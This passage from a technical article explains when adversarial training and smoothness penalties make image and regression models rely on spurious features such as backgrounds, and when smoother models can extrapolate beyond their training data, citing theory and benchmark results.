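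Other work suggests that the benefits depend on the setting. *Unsupervised Robust Domain Adaptation* (2025) reports that adding adversarial training directly to domain adaptation slightly improved robustness to attacks but substantially lowered accuracy on clean target inputs. It attributes the drop in accuracy to a conflict between aligning the domains and training for robustness, which the lack of reliable target labels makes worse.

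A few target labels could, in principle, show which class a cluster belongs to, but *Learning from Limited and Imperfect Data* (2025) cites earlier evidence that unmodified VADA does not benefit from them. Its version, VAADA, keeps VAT and entropy minimisation but treats the labelled target examples like source data and aligns both with the unlabelled target inputs. The paper also uses the cluster assumption to choose which target inputs people should label.

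## When does smoothing make a model rely on spurious features?

In a photograph of a cow, the grass often fills more of the picture than the cow. A small perturbation may disturb the evidence for the cow more easily than the evidence for grass, so a network trained to withstand such perturbations may depend more on the grass. *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness* (Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi, 2022) shows that adversarial training can make a linear model rely on spurious features in this way, and reports signs of the same effect in image networks.

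### The attacked loss of a linear model

Suppose a model predicts the number θ·x, and let r = y − θ·x be its residual, the error on the unperturbed input. Adding δ to the input changes the residual to r − θ·δ. Hölder's inequality limits the change:

|θ·δ| ≤ ‖δ‖_p ‖θ‖_q, where 1/p + 1/q = 1.

The norm with index q is the *dual* of the attack norm. The ℓ2 norm is its own dual. The dual of ℓ∞ is ℓ1, the sum of absolute values, and the dual of ℓ1 is ℓ∞, the largest absolute value. Some δ of length ε reaches the limit, and either δ or −δ pushes the residual further from zero. Therefore

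max over ‖δ‖_p ≤ ε of (y − θ·(x + δ))² = (|r| + ε‖θ‖_q)².

With a residual of 0.2, weights (3, 4) and ε = 0.1, the attacked loss is (0.2 + 0.5)² = 0.49 under an ℓ2 attack and (0.2 + 0.7)² = 0.81 under an ℓ∞ attack. Among weights that fit the training data equally well, adversarial training therefore favors those with the smallest dual norm, whether they belong to core or spurious features.

### One core and one spurious feature

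Suppose the label y is 1 or −1, and the core feature x₁ and the spurious feature x₂ both equal y in every training example. The weights θ = (1, 0) use only the core feature, and the weights θ = (½, ½) use both features. Both sets of weights fit the training data perfectly, so the attacked loss for each is ε²‖θ‖_q².

The weights (1, 0) have an ℓ2 norm of 1, and the weights (½, ½) have a norm of about 0.71. With ε = 0.5, their losses under attack are 0.25 and 0.125, so ℓ2 adversarial training moves weight onto the spurious feature. When the model uses both features, the attacker has to split a perturbation of limited size between them. For the input (1, 1), reducing the prediction to zero takes a perturbation of length 1 if the model uses only x₁, and 1.41 if it uses both.

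The two solutions are equally robust to an ℓ∞ attack because both have an ℓ1 norm of 1. The attacker can move every feature by the full ε at once, so using a second feature gives no protection. But if the spurious feature is three times as large, with x₂ = 3y, the weights (0, ⅓) also fit perfectly and have an ℓ1 norm of only ⅓, so ℓ∞ training puts no weight on the core feature.

The next table shows the weights with the smallest dual norm and their predictions for an example with label 1 after the spurious feature changes sign. The weights (1, 0) would still predict 1.

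| Attack norm | Size of x₂ in training | Weights learned | Prediction after the reversal |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ2 | 1 | (½, ½) | 0 |
| ℓ∞ | 1 | Any split between (1, 0) and (0, 1) | Between 1 and −1 |
| ℓ1 | 1 | (½, ½) | 0 |
| ℓ2 | 3 | (0.1, 0.3) | −0.8 |
| ℓ∞ | 3 | (0, ⅓) | −1 |
| ℓ1 | 3 | (¼, ¼) | −0.5 |

*Surprises in adversarially-trained linear regression* (2022) proves that this holds more generally. When the attack radius is below some threshold, the perfectly fitting weights with the smallest dual norm solve the adversarial training problem. In the first row, the threshold is √2. Above it, the attack is so strong that setting all weights to zero gives a lower loss.

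However, the example doesn't show that adversarial training is worse than standard training. Gradient descent from zero weights also finds the perfect fit with the smallest ℓ2 norm, so standard training would learn the same weights as ℓ2 adversarial training here. An example that distinguishes the two methods needs a spurious feature that is sometimes wrong.

### When the spurious feature is sometimes wrong

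Suppose that x₂ equals y in 90% of the training examples and −y in the rest, while x₁ always equals y. With enough data, standard training learns the weights (1, 0), because any weight on x₂ causes errors. ℓ2 adversarial training learns the same weights as long as ε is at most 0.2. With a larger radius, it puts some weight on x₂, which causes some errors but makes the norm smaller. At ε = 0.5 it learns about (0.8, 0.2), which lowers the attacked loss from 0.25 to 0.22. If the spurious feature x₂ then equals −y in every example, the prediction for label 1 falls from 1 to 0.6.

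ℓ∞ training keeps the weights (1, 0) at any radius below 1. If the spurious feature is three times as large, though, ℓ∞ training with ε = 0.5 also puts some weight on it, and the prediction after the reversal is about 0.65.

Moayeri and colleagues studied a similar model in which the features follow a Gaussian distribution and the label depends only on the core features plus noise. The expected attacked loss is then

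c₂σ² + (c₁σ + ε‖θ‖_q)²,

where σ² is the ordinary expected squared error, c₁ = √(2/π) ≈ 0.80 and c₂ = 1 − c₁² ≈ 0.36. With unlimited data, standard training minimises σ and gives spurious features no weight. Near this minimum, a small change in the weights hardly affects σ but can noticeably reduce the norm. ℓ2 training therefore generally moves some weight to spurious features that are correlated with the core ones, even when ε is small.

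For ℓ∞ attacks, the size of the spurious feature matters. With one core and one spurious feature, setting the derivatives of the expected loss to zero shows that the spurious feature gets no weight as long as

correlation × (standard deviation of spurious feature / standard deviation of core feature) ≤ 1.

If the correlation is 0.8, ℓ∞ training uses the spurious feature only if that feature varies more than 1.25 times as much as the core feature.

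Moayeri and colleagues computed the solutions for two core and three spurious features. With ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks, the spurious features' share of the squared weights grew with ε. With ℓ∞ attacks, it grew only after they scaled up the spurious features. They then broke the correlation by adding random noise to the process that generated the spurious features. A model that used all the features was always more vulnerable to this change than one that used only the core features.

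These results assume that core and spurious features are separate parts of the input, as with an animal and its background. Moayeri and colleagues point out that real features can be entangled, as when a spurious colour covers the object. They also analysed the expected loss, which leaves out errors from limited training data.

### Other smoothness penalties

The Jacobian of a linear model θ·x is θ at every input, so penalising its squared norm is the same as *ridge regression*, which adds λ‖θ‖² to the average squared error. Bombari and Mondelli (2025), in *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, analysed how this penalty affects reliance on spurious features. They replaced the core part of each input with an unrelated one, for example replacing a boat with a truck but keeping the background, and measured the covariance between the model's prediction and the original label.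 This covariance is zero if the model ignores the background.

With more training examples than input dimensions and no penalty, the covariance was zero on average in their linear model. It rose as λ increased, then fell back towards zero when λ became very large. The same happens to the spurious weight in the two-feature example with 90% agreement:

| λ | Core weight | Spurious weight | Spurious weight / core weight |
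|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.81 | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| 0.6 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.77 |

Beyond λ = 0.6 the spurious weight falls, but only because the penalty shrinks all the weights. The ratio of the spurious weight to the core weight keeps growing. The predictions of a classifier that uses only the sign of the score depend on this ratio, so a very strong penalty does not make it rely less on the spurious feature.

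Tuning on in-distribution data doesn't prevent the problem either. Bombari and Mondelli prove that reliance on spurious features is still increasing with λ at the value that gives the lowest in-distribution test loss, under conditions that include uncorrelated core features and enough data. The background helps in-distribution, as colour did in ColorMNIST.

They also show why a large network may use spurious features even without an explicit penalty. Their proof covers a *random features* model, a network with one very wide hidden layer in which training adjusts only the output weights. Even with λ = 0, this model makes nearly the same predictions as a linear model with a positive ridge penalty. In experiments on coloured digits and on photographs of boats and trucks, an ordinary two-layer network also relied on spurious features when λ was close to zero. So standard training may already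 have the problem that Moayeri and colleagues attribute to adversarial training.

### Why backgrounds attract ℓ2 training

The linear formula also suggests why the choice of norm should matter for backgrounds. Suppose an image's object covers 10,000 pixels and its background 40,000, and every pixel equals y during training. A model that averages the k pixels of one region gives each pixel a weight of 1/k. The ℓ1 norm of these weights is 1 for any k, so ℓ∞ training favors neither region. The ℓ2 norm is 1/√k, which is 0.01 for the object and 0.005 for the background, so ℓ2 training favors the background.

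ℓ2 training therefore favours large regions. Its best solution here averages all 50,000 pixels, so 80% of the score comes from the background. If the background then reverses, the prediction for label 1 is 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6. For ℓ∞ training, the area of a feature doesn't matter, but its contrast does, because a feature with three times the contrast needs only a third of the total weight.

*Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression* (2023) lists classification and nonlinear models as directions for future work. Real networks are nonlinear, so experiments are needed to test whether they behave the same way.

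### Twenty adversarially trained networks

Moayeri and colleagues tested 20 networks trained adversarially on ImageNet. Half were ResNet-18s and half ResNet-50s, with five ℓ2 radii from 0.25 to 5 and five ℓ∞ radii from 0.5/255 to 8/255 for each architecture. They compared each with a network of the same architecture after standard training, using five benchmarks:

- *ObjectNet* contains photographs of household objects in unusual places and positions.
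- *RIVAL10* has ten classes and marks which pixels belong to the object. The researchers added noise to the object or to the background, and compared the resulting losses of accuracy.
- *Salient ImageNet-1M* allows the same comparison with all 1,000 ImageNet classes, using marked core regions.
- *ImageNet-9* pastes objects onto new backgrounds. The *background gap* is the accuracy with backgrounds from the same class minus the accuracy with random backgrounds.
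- *Waterbirds* pastes land birds and water birds onto land and water backgrounds, which match the bird in 95% of training images. The test compares accuracy on matching and mismatched backgrounds.

| Benchmark | ℓ2 adversarial training | ℓ∞ adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| ObjectNet accuracy divided by ImageNet accuracy | Lower | Lower |
| RIVAL10, sensitivity to the object relative to the background | Lower as the radius grows | Lower |
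| Salient ImageNet-1M, sensitivity to core regions relative to the rest | Lower as the radius grows | No consistent drop |
| ImageNet-9, background gap | Larger in 9 of 10 networks | Larger in 5 of 10 |
| Waterbirds, loss of accuracy on mismatched backgrounds | Larger in 10 of 10 networks | Larger in 6 of 10 |

ℓ2 training has a consistent effect across these tests, and the effect can be large. For the ResNet-50 trained with an ℓ2 radius of 5, random backgrounds in ImageNet-9 lowered accuracy by 18.9% of its original value, compared with 9.7% after standard training. That radius is extreme, however, and it also reduced accuracy on clean ImageNet images from 75.8% to 56.1%. The smallest radius, 0.25, reduced it only to 74.1%. The gaps on ImageNet-9 and Waterbirds grew almost steadily with the radius, so the mild adversarial training that worked best on corrupted images should increase reliance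 on backgrounds much less.

For ℓ∞ training, 5 out of 10 and 6 out of 10 are about what we would expect if the method had no effect. Weaker training is unlikely to explain the difference between the norms, because the researchers paired radii that give similar clean accuracy. For example, the ResNet-50s reached 70.4% with an ℓ2 radius of 1 and 69.1% with an ℓ∞ radius of 2/255. The difference between the norms fits the argument that ℓ2 training favours large regions.

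Moayeri and colleagues suggest another reason why ℓ∞ training reduced relative sensitivity to the object on RIVAL10 but not on Salient ImageNet-1M. With 1,000 varied classes, a smaller perturbation may be enough to make one class's background look like another's, so backgrounds would be smaller features in the theory's sense. They didn't measure feature sizes, so this is a conjecture.

The ObjectNet result is weaker evidence than the others. Dividing by ImageNet accuracy does not fully correct for the lower accuracy of adversarially trained networks. If every network scored 40 points lower on ObjectNet than on ImageNet, a fall from 76% to 56% on ImageNet would lower the ratio from 0.47 to 0.29, even if the network's use of backgrounds did not change. ObjectNet also varies object rotation and camera viewpoint, which affects the core features as well. By contrast, Moayeri and colleagues found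 that the ratio for ImageNet-C, whose corruptions leave the background in place, was roughly the same for all networks.

For Waterbirds, the researchers kept the ImageNet representation fixed and trained only a new linear head, so the adversarial training never used the Waterbirds data, where 95% of the birds appear on matching backgrounds. A head trained on these robust representations depends more on backgrounds, perhaps because the representations keep less of the detail that distinguishes the birds. We can't infer from this result what adversarial training on Waterbirds itself would do.

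The results for ℓ2 training also held for five other architectures, each tested at a radius of 3. In a wider ResNet-50, ℓ2 training with a radius of 5 made the background gap on ImageNet-9 50% larger than after standard training, but ℓ∞ training sometimes made the network less dependent on backgrounds. Moayeri and colleagues' theory can't explain this improvement, because in their model standard training doesn't use spurious features. A possible explanation, based on Bombari and Mondelli's results, is that standard training already makes a large network rely on the background, so ℓ∞ training can reduce that reliance.

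### Spurious features can improve robustness to attacks

Moayeri and colleagues found a case where using a spurious feature made networks less vulnerable to attacks, although researchers have often blamed that vulnerability on spurious features. They tinted CIFAR-10 images by raising one colour channel by 0.25, on a scale from 0 to 1. Most images from five classes became redder, and most from the other five greener. They then trained ResNet-18s in the standard way and attacked them on test images with the same pattern of tints.

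Networks trained with a stronger link between tint and class were more accurate on clean images, and under attack this advantage grew to as much as four times its size on clean images. The tint is hard to attack because removing it from all 1,024 pixels takes an ℓ2 perturbation of length 0.25 × √1,024 = 8, or an ℓ∞ perturbation of about 64/255, far above the usual radii of 0.5 and 8/255, respectively.

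High accuracy under attack can therefore come partly from a spurious feature that is too large for the attack to change. Testing on images from the training distribution can't reveal this, because the feature still predicts the label there.

### When ℓ∞ perturbations reduce the reliance

*On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness* (Wang, Pan and Wang, 2026) examines the cases where perturbations help. In the paper's model, the core feature is centred on μ₁ for one class and −μ₁ for the other. The spurious feature is centred on μ₂ or −μ₂ and matches the class with probability ζ. Both features have Gaussian noise. The *separability* of a feature is m = μ²/variance, so a large m means the feature's two groups overlap little. For features with several dimensions, the formula is μᵀΣ⁻¹μ, where Σ is the noise covariance matrix.

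Standard adversarial training is difficult to analyse because the model and the perturbations keep changing in response to each other. Wang, Pan and Wang replaced it with a *two-stage proxy*:

1. Fit a linear classifier to the clean training data.
2. Shift every training point by ε in the direction that most lowers this classifier's score for the correct class.
3. Fit a second classifier to the shifted points.
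4. Compare both classifiers on clean data in which the spurious feature matches the class only half of the time.

With ℓ2 perturbations, the second classifier did not consistently improve on the first. With ℓ∞ perturbations, accuracy on the balanced data fell if the spurious feature was easier to separate and nearly always matched the class. Accuracy could rise if the match was only moderate, or if the match was strong but the core feature was easier to separate.

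A simplified version with least-squares classifiers and one number per feature shows how this works. The average signal is μ₁ for the core feature but only (2ζ − 1)μ₂ for the spurious one, because the mismatched examples cancel part of it. An ℓ∞ perturbation subtracts ε from both. The feature with the smaller average signal loses a larger share of it and gets relatively less weight in the second classifier. With μ₁ = 1 and ε = 0.1, the core feature always loses 10%:

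| μ₂ | Match with the class, ζ | Average spurious signal | Share lost | Reliance on the spurious feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 75% | 0.75 | 13% | Falls |
| 1.5 | 95% | 1.35 | 7% | Rises |
| 1 | 95% | 0.90 | 11% | Falls |

An ℓ2 perturbation instead shifts each feature in proportion to its weight in the first classifier. Mismatched examples make the spurious feature noisier, so its weight is small relative to its signal. Whenever ζ is between 50% and 100%, the perturbation therefore removes a smaller share of the spurious feature's signal than of the core feature's, and the second classifier relies more on the spurious feature.

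The simplified version also shows that the spurious feature's size matters, not just its separability. If the feature and its noise both become three times larger, m stays the same, but a perturbation of size ε removes only a third as large a fraction of the signal. Wang, Pan and Wang's calculations fix the noise variance at 1, so separability and size always change together. Moayeri and colleagues' theory distinguishes the two, and size is what matters for an ℓ∞ attack.

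The evidence for these conditions comes entirely from synthetic data with two features and linear classifiers. Training with new perturbations at every step gave results similar to the proxy's on the same data, which suggests the proxy is a reasonable substitute in this simple setting. The calculated accuracies are less reliable, because the printed formula for the second classifier can give values above 100%. Wang, Pan and Wang left real data for future work, partly because separability is hard to measure in such data.

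### What to expect from a given dataset

For ℓ2 training, both analyses predict more reliance on spurious features in most cases, and the area argument suggests that the effect is greatest for features that cover much of the image. For ℓ∞ training, the analyses suggest that reliance increases when the spurious signal multiplied by 2ζ − 1 is larger than the core signal, where ζ is the share of training images in which the spurious feature matches the class. If that share is 95%, the spurious signal would have to be more than about 1.1 times as large as the core signal. If it is 75%, the spurious signal would have to be more than twice as large.

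| Spurious feature | ℓ2 training | ℓ∞ training |
|---|---|---|
| Covers a large area, high contrast, almost always matches | Much more reliance | More reliance |
| Covers a large area, moderate contrast, often wrong | More reliance | Less reliance |
| Small and faint | Little change | Less reliance |

These are predictions about the direction of the effect, and they extend a linear theory to networks. Even if ℓ∞ training drops some features, the ones it keeps may not be the core features. *Releasing Inequality Phenomenon in ℓ∞-norm Adversarial Training via Input Gradient Distillation* (2023) cites evidence that ℓ∞ training makes image networks depend on fewer parts of the input, and that this makes them less reliable.

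Someone with a real dataset could estimate the sizes by separating objects from backgrounds, training a classifier on each, and measuring how large a perturbation is needed to change each classifier's predictions. A more direct check is to train one network with perturbations and one without, then test both on images with swapped backgrounds.

A recent experiment found a large improvement after adversarial training. In *Attack logics, not outputs*, Dankworth, Mächtle and colleagues (2026) pasted small coloured rectangles into photographs of traffic signs, a different one for each class, so that networks could learn the rectangle instead of the sign. They then retrained the networks on a mixture of clean and adversarially perturbed images. The table gives F1 scores on the original data. The last two columns show the same retraining for networks that had never learned the shortcut.

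| Network | With shortcut, before | With shortcut, after | No shortcut, before | No shortcut, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-5 | 0.522 | 0.965 | 0.968 | 0.973 |
| M3 | 0.989 | 0.989 | 0.985 | 0.993 |
| ResNet-8 | 0.296 | 0.861 | 0.831 | 0.907 |
| Vision transformer | 0.132 | 0.926 | 0.917 | 0.932 |
| VGG-16 | 0.689 | 0.988 | 0.880 | 0.990 |

Four of the five networks recovered almost completely from the shortcut. ℓ2 training is also less likely to make a model rely on a small rectangle than on a whole background, so the result need not contradict Moayeri and colleagues. But the comparison doesn't include networks retrained for the same time without perturbations. VGG-16 gained 0.11 even when there was no shortcut to remove, so part of the recovery may come from the additional training. If the clean images used for retraining lacked the rectangles, ordinary retraining could also have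 removed the shortcut.

Dankworth and colleagues also tried perturbations that make a network violate a rule, such as "a red octagon is a stop sign". Three of the networks with the shortcut scored slightly higher when retrained on these, including the vision transformer, which scored 0.939 instead of 0.926. The effect of a perturbation may therefore depend on which features it changes as well as on its size.

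An experiment on Waterbirds supports this more strongly, although its method is not adversarial training. *Training on Plausible Counterfactuals Removes Spurious Correlations* (2025) describes networks trained on images altered to resemble another class and labelled as that class. When the alterations were ordinary adversarial perturbations, the networks relied heavily on backgrounds. When they were plausible counterfactuals, which make the image look realistic for the new class, the networks attended more to the bird. Their accuracy on the worst-performing combination of bird and background, water birds on land, was 12% higher than after standard training. That combination has only 56 training images.

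## Can a smoother model extrapolate beyond its training data?

A price model trained on small flats has no nearby example to go by when it has to price a castle. A smoothness limit still bounds its error there, but the bound weakens with distance. Suppose the true function f has Lipschitz constant L_f and the model g has constant L_g. Let x be a new input, x₀ the nearest training input and r the distance between them. Moving from x₀ to x changes f by at most L_f·r and g by at most L_g·r, so

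|g(x) − f(x)| ≤ |g(x₀) − f(x₀)| + (L_f + L_g) · r.

If the error at x₀ is 0.1, r = 2, L_f = 2 and L_g = 3, the error at x is at most 10.1. Smoothing the model to L_g = 1 lowers this limit to 6.1. Further smoothing cannot lower it below L_f·r = 4, because L_f depends on the true function, which training doesn't change.

In *Into the Danger Zone*, Adcock, Brugiapaglia and Wang (2026) discuss a version of the bound for whole distributions, in which the penalty for the shift grows with L_f + L_g and with the Wasserstein distance. They point out that this bound quickly becomes useless. If the training inputs are spread evenly over the cube [0, 1]^d and the test inputs over [0, 1 + δ]^d, the distance grows in proportion to δ√d. With 300 variables, making each side 10% longer gives a W₂ distance of 1. More training data can reduce the error inside the support but not this distance, so the bound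 never approaches zero.

### When a cap on the slope forces an error

Suppose the true function is y = 2x, both on the training range from 0 to 1 and beyond it. A model correctly predicts y = 2 at x = 1, but its slope is capped at 1 beyond that point. At x = 3 it predicts at most 4, while the true value is 6. For any slope cap L below 2, the error at distance r past the training range is at least (2 − L)r, however much training data there is. If the cap also applies inside the training range, the model can't fit the training data either. Its best fit by squared error is y = x + 0.5, and it then predicts at most 3.5 at x = 3.

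If all we know about the true function beyond the training data is its Lipschitz constant, continuing flat from the edge of the data gives the smallest worst-case error. Suppose the data end at x = 1, and the function equals 2x up to that point and never has a slope steeper than 2. Its value at x = 3 could then be anything from −2 to 6. Predicting 2, the value at the edge, limits the error to 4, and any other prediction could be off by more. Smoothing is therefore a reasonable precaution when the function may turn either way, but a poor choice when the trend continues.

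These errors matter less for classification. If the task is only to say whether y exceeds 1, the capped model's prediction of 4 gives the right answer.

A slope penalty can also reduce the error outside the training range, by making the model less sensitive to noise. Take the truth y = 2x again, with training inputs spread evenly from −1 to 1 and noise of standard deviation 2 in the labels. Fit a line θx by ridge regression with penalty λθ². The typical (root mean square) error of the prediction at x = 3 is then:

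| Training examples | λ = 0 | λ = 1/12 | λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 3.0 | 2.7 | 4.6 |
| 1,200 | 0.3 | 1.2 | 4.5 |

A mild penalty helps a little with 12 examples, but the same penalty makes the error four times as large with 1,200. The error at any x is x times the error in the slope, so the best λ is the same inside and outside the training range. The penalty helps here only because the data are noisy, and the line already has the right form.

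### Straight lines far from the data

Even without a smoothness penalty, a ReLU network eventually becomes linear along any straight path leading away from the origin, because it is made of finitely many linear pieces. *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) proves how fast this happens for a two-layer network in an idealised setting, with infinite width and infinitely small training steps. The slope at distance t from the origin differs from its final value by an amount that shrinks in proportion to 1/t. In the paper's experiments with ordinary networks of various depths and widths, a straight line explained more than 99% of the variation in predictions just outside the training range.

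A ReLU network can fit a curve inside the training range and still predict it badly outside that range. Suppose a network fits y = x² between −1 and 1 and then continues with the slope at the edge, which is 2. At x = 3 it predicts 5, but the correct value is 9. In the experiments, networks failed to extrapolate quadratic, cosine and square-root functions but extrapolated linear ones well.

A network may still extrapolate poorly when the target function is linear. Xu and colleagues' theorem for linear targets requires training inputs in every direction from the origin, such as inputs that fill a cube around it. When they held one input coordinate constant during training, or allowed only one sign for some coordinates, the extrapolation error was much larger. They relate this to spurious correlations. If camels appear only in deserts, the training data lack some combinations of features, and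 the network may extrapolate wrongly to them.

A global Lipschitz limit caps the slope of these straight lines. This can stop a network from extrapolating steeply in a direction where the data are noisy, but the lines stay straight, so the network still can't follow x². If the cap is 1, the prediction at x = 3 falls from 5 to at most 3, which is further from the true value of 9. A penalty at the training points affects the lines only indirectly, through the weights that both regions share.

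If a coordinate never varies in training, the training data don't determine the model's slope along it, so a gradient penalty sets that slope to zero, at least in a linear model. This is correct if the coordinate is irrelevant, but if the true output changes by 2 for each unit of the coordinate, the model misses all of that change.

### Drift towards a constant

By contrast, *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (Kang, Setlur and colleagues, 2023) reports that as inputs became less like the training data, predictions often moved towards the *optimal constant solution*. This is the single prediction that minimises the training loss if the network must ignore its input. For a classifier trained with cross-entropy, it gives each class a probability equal to its frequency in the training data, so each of ten equally common classes gets 10%.

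Kang and colleagues tested eight datasets, including corrupted CIFAR-10 images, renditions and sketches of ImageNet objects, and product reviews. To measure how unusual a test set was, they trained a small classifier to distinguish it from the training data. Except with adversarial inputs, the easier the two were to tell apart, the closer the predictions generally were to the constant.

Trained weight matrices respond strongly to only a few directions, and the hidden representations of training inputs tend to lie along them. Representations of unfamiliar inputs lie partly outside these directions, so the signal shrinks from layer to layer. The output then depends mostly on the biases, the constants that each layer adds regardless of the input. When Kang and colleagues set a late representation to zero, the remaining layers produced something close to the optimal constant solution.

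This doesn't necessarily contradict Xu and colleagues, because the two papers move away from the training data differently. Xu and colleagues follow a ray, along which the input itself grows, so a line with a nonzero slope grows without limit. In a ReLU network without biases, doubling the input doubles the output, so the signal can't shrink to nothing. Kang and colleagues use inputs such as sketches and rotated digits, whose pixel values are in the usual range but arranged in unfamiliar ways. Their theory likewise considers only inputs of length at most 1.

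A smoothness penalty might speed up the drift toward a constant prediction, which has a slope of zero, but it can also slow the drift. Suppose a two-class network gives a training image a probability of 99%, which corresponds to a score of about 4.6. By the m/L argument, its prediction can't fall to 50% within 4.6 units of that image if L = 1, or within 1.15 units if L = 4. The smoother network may therefore stay confident, and possibly wrong, farther from the image.

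Drifting to a constant can make a model's answers cautious, though not correct. Kang and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 networks to predict a reward of +1 for the correct class, −4 for a wrong class and 0 for abstaining. A class chosen without looking at the image earns 0.1 × 1 − 0.9 × 4 = −3.5 on average, so the best constant choice is to abstain. As the images became noisier, these networks abstained more often. Standard classifiers, which never learn a value for abstaining, kept choosing a class.

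### Why a bounded slope says so little

The functions 1.5 − x and |1.5 − x| are identical on the training range from −1 to 1, and both have a Lipschitz constant of 1. At x = 3, however, the first is −1.5 and the second is 1.5. Neither the training data nor a smoothness penalty gives a reason to prefer one over the other.

In *Phase Transition in Nonparametric Minimax Rates for Covariate Shifts on Approximate Manifolds*, Wang, Deb and Mukherjee (2025) remark that source data offer "little to no value" to nonparametric estimators when the source and target supports are disjoint. Such estimators assume only some smoothness and infer each value from nearby examples. If the true function instead has a known formula with a few unknown parameters, every example helps determine those parameters, wherever it lies. Wang, Deb and Mukherjee make the remark in their introduction, and their theorems cover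 targets within the source support.

*Holomorphic* functions lie between these extremes. They have no fixed formula, but they extend to complex numbers so that a power series describes them near every point. Two holomorphic functions that agree on an interval agree throughout any connected domain they share. The function |1.5 − x| has a kink, so if the true function is holomorphic everywhere, only 1.5 − x remains. This holds however steep the function is. For example, sin(100x) has slopes of up to 100, but its values on any short interval still determine it everywhere.

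Uniqueness requires perfect data, however. The Chebyshev polynomial T₁₀, which has degree 10, stays between −1 and 1 on the training range but reaches about 512 at x = 1.25. An error of 0.001 × T₁₀, invisible for most purposes inside the range, becomes 0.51 just outside it. For degree n the growth at a point ω is roughly ζ(ω)ⁿ/2, where

ζ(ω) = ω + √(ω² − 1).

At ω = 1.25, ζ is 2, so each extra degree doubles the error. Extrapolation is possible only if this growth is limited and the data determine the true function.

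### Extrapolating holomorphic functions

Adcock and colleagues show that stable extrapolation is possible for some holomorphic functions of many variables. They assume the training inputs are spread evenly between −1 and 1 in every variable, and the test inputs lie in a larger box, between −ω_i and ω_i in variable i. Within that larger box, the test inputs can follow any distribution, even one with all its mass outside the training box.

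The truth must extend holomorphically beyond the box by a specified amount. For each variable, draw an ellipse in the complex plane that has foci at −1 and 1 and reaches s_i beyond 1 on the real line. The function must be holomorphic, with values of size at most 1, for every choice of ellipses that satisfies

Σ b_i s_i ≤ B.

Here B is a limit on the total reach across all variables, with the reach in variable i weighted by b_i. A small b_i means the function is very regular in that variable. The theory requires the b_i to decrease quickly, so the function must be increasingly regular in the later variables.

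Suppose that the test box has the same size ω in all directions, that the b_i decrease, and that Σ b_i^p is finite for some p between 0 and 1. If

(ζ(ω)^(2/p − 1) − 1) · Σ b_i < B,

then m noiseless training examples are enough to bring the greatest error in the whole test box down to order m^(1 − 1/p), apart from logarithmic factors, with high probability. A smaller p gives a faster rate but a smaller box. If the budget B is seven times Σ b_i and the b_i decrease fast enough for each p, the trade-off is:

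| p | Order of the error | Test box reaches up to |
|---|---|---|
| 2/5 | m^(−1.5) | 1.14 |
| 1/2 | m^(−1) | 1.25 |
| 2/3 | m^(−0.5) | 1.59 |
| Close to 1 | Hardly shrinks | 4.06 |

Ten times as much data thus reduces the bound about tenfold in a box that reaches nearly to 1.25. The guaranteed rate inside the training box is also m^(−1) for the same p, so extrapolation changes the constant but not the rate. With one variable, the error falls exponentially with m inside the training range, but only as a power of m under stable extrapolation. Adcock and colleagues call this difference a "blessing of high dimensionality".

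The box can even grow without limit in the later variables if the function is regular enough in those variables. For example, if b_i is proportional to i^(−3), with a small enough constant, and ω_i grows like √i, the guaranteed error is about m^(−0.75), compared with m^(−2) inside the training box.

The proof replaces the added Wasserstein term with a multiplier, Δ. For any two models in a chosen class, we can divide their greatest difference in the test box by their root mean square difference on the training distribution. Δ is the largest such ratio. If Δ = 10, two models that differ by 0.001 on the training distribution differ by at most 0.01 in the test box. If the class also contains a model close to the truth in both places, more training data can drive the test error towards zero. Adcock and colleagues construct classes of polynomials with k terms for which Δ is at most √k. They choose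 the terms so that high powers appear only where extrapolation won't magnify them too much.

Noise in the labels limits the accuracy that the theorem can guarantee. If every label may be wrong by up to 10⁻⁶ and p = 1/2, the best guaranteed accuracy is of order (10⁻⁶)^(2/3) = 10⁻⁴. The errors can be adversarial, so they may not average out over many examples.

This result depends on the regularity of the true function, which a smoothness penalty on the model can't supply. The method also requires the size of the test box, though not the values of b_i. Its polynomial version would require solving a separate least-squares problem for each of a huge number of sets of terms. The neural networks in the theorem imitate these polynomials, with hidden weights restricted to certain values, so the result doesn't cover networks trained in the usual way.

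### Numerical tests of the theory

Adcock and colleagues tested more practical methods, which had no information about the test box. Their polynomial experiments used a product of simple fractions in 8 or 32 variables, which is holomorphic in any box that reaches less than 3. For 32 variables, the theory guarantees convergence only if the box reaches less than about 1.34. The error still fell as a power of the number of examples when the box reached 1.6 and 1.8, which suggests that the condition may be stricter than necessary. But the experiments covered only one family of functions, and the theorem must hold even for the worst function in its class.

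They also trained ordinary networks with the tanh activation, a smooth S-shaped curve, on formulas from engineering. The table shows how fast the error fell with more data, expressed as an exponent. An exponent of 0.4 means that ten times as much data divides the error by 10^0.4, or about 2.5.

| Function | Variables | Test box reaches | Test inputs outside the training box | Exponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
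| Circuit | 6 | 1 | 0% | 0.40 |
| Circuit | 6 | 1.3 | 79% | 0.19 |
| Piston | 7 | 1 | 0% | 0.44 |
| Piston | 7 | 1.4 | 91% | 0.21 |

The networks extrapolated beyond the training box, but their error fell more slowly with added data there than inside it. With the largest test boxes, ten times as much data reduced the error by a factor of only about 1.6.

The theory extends to *operators*, which turn one function into another. In one experiment, a model predicted the pressure of a fluid in a porous material from a map of the material's permeability. In another, a model predicted how a swirling fluid develops from its initial state. The researchers trained on smooth inputs and tested on rougher ones, which had stronger fine detail. The error again fell with more training data, but more slowly for rougher test inputs. It also fell slowly when the training maps varied smoothly and the test maps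 jumped between constant values. These experiments support the theory only by analogy, because their training inputs came from distributions without the strict bound that the theorem requires.

### Building in the right structure

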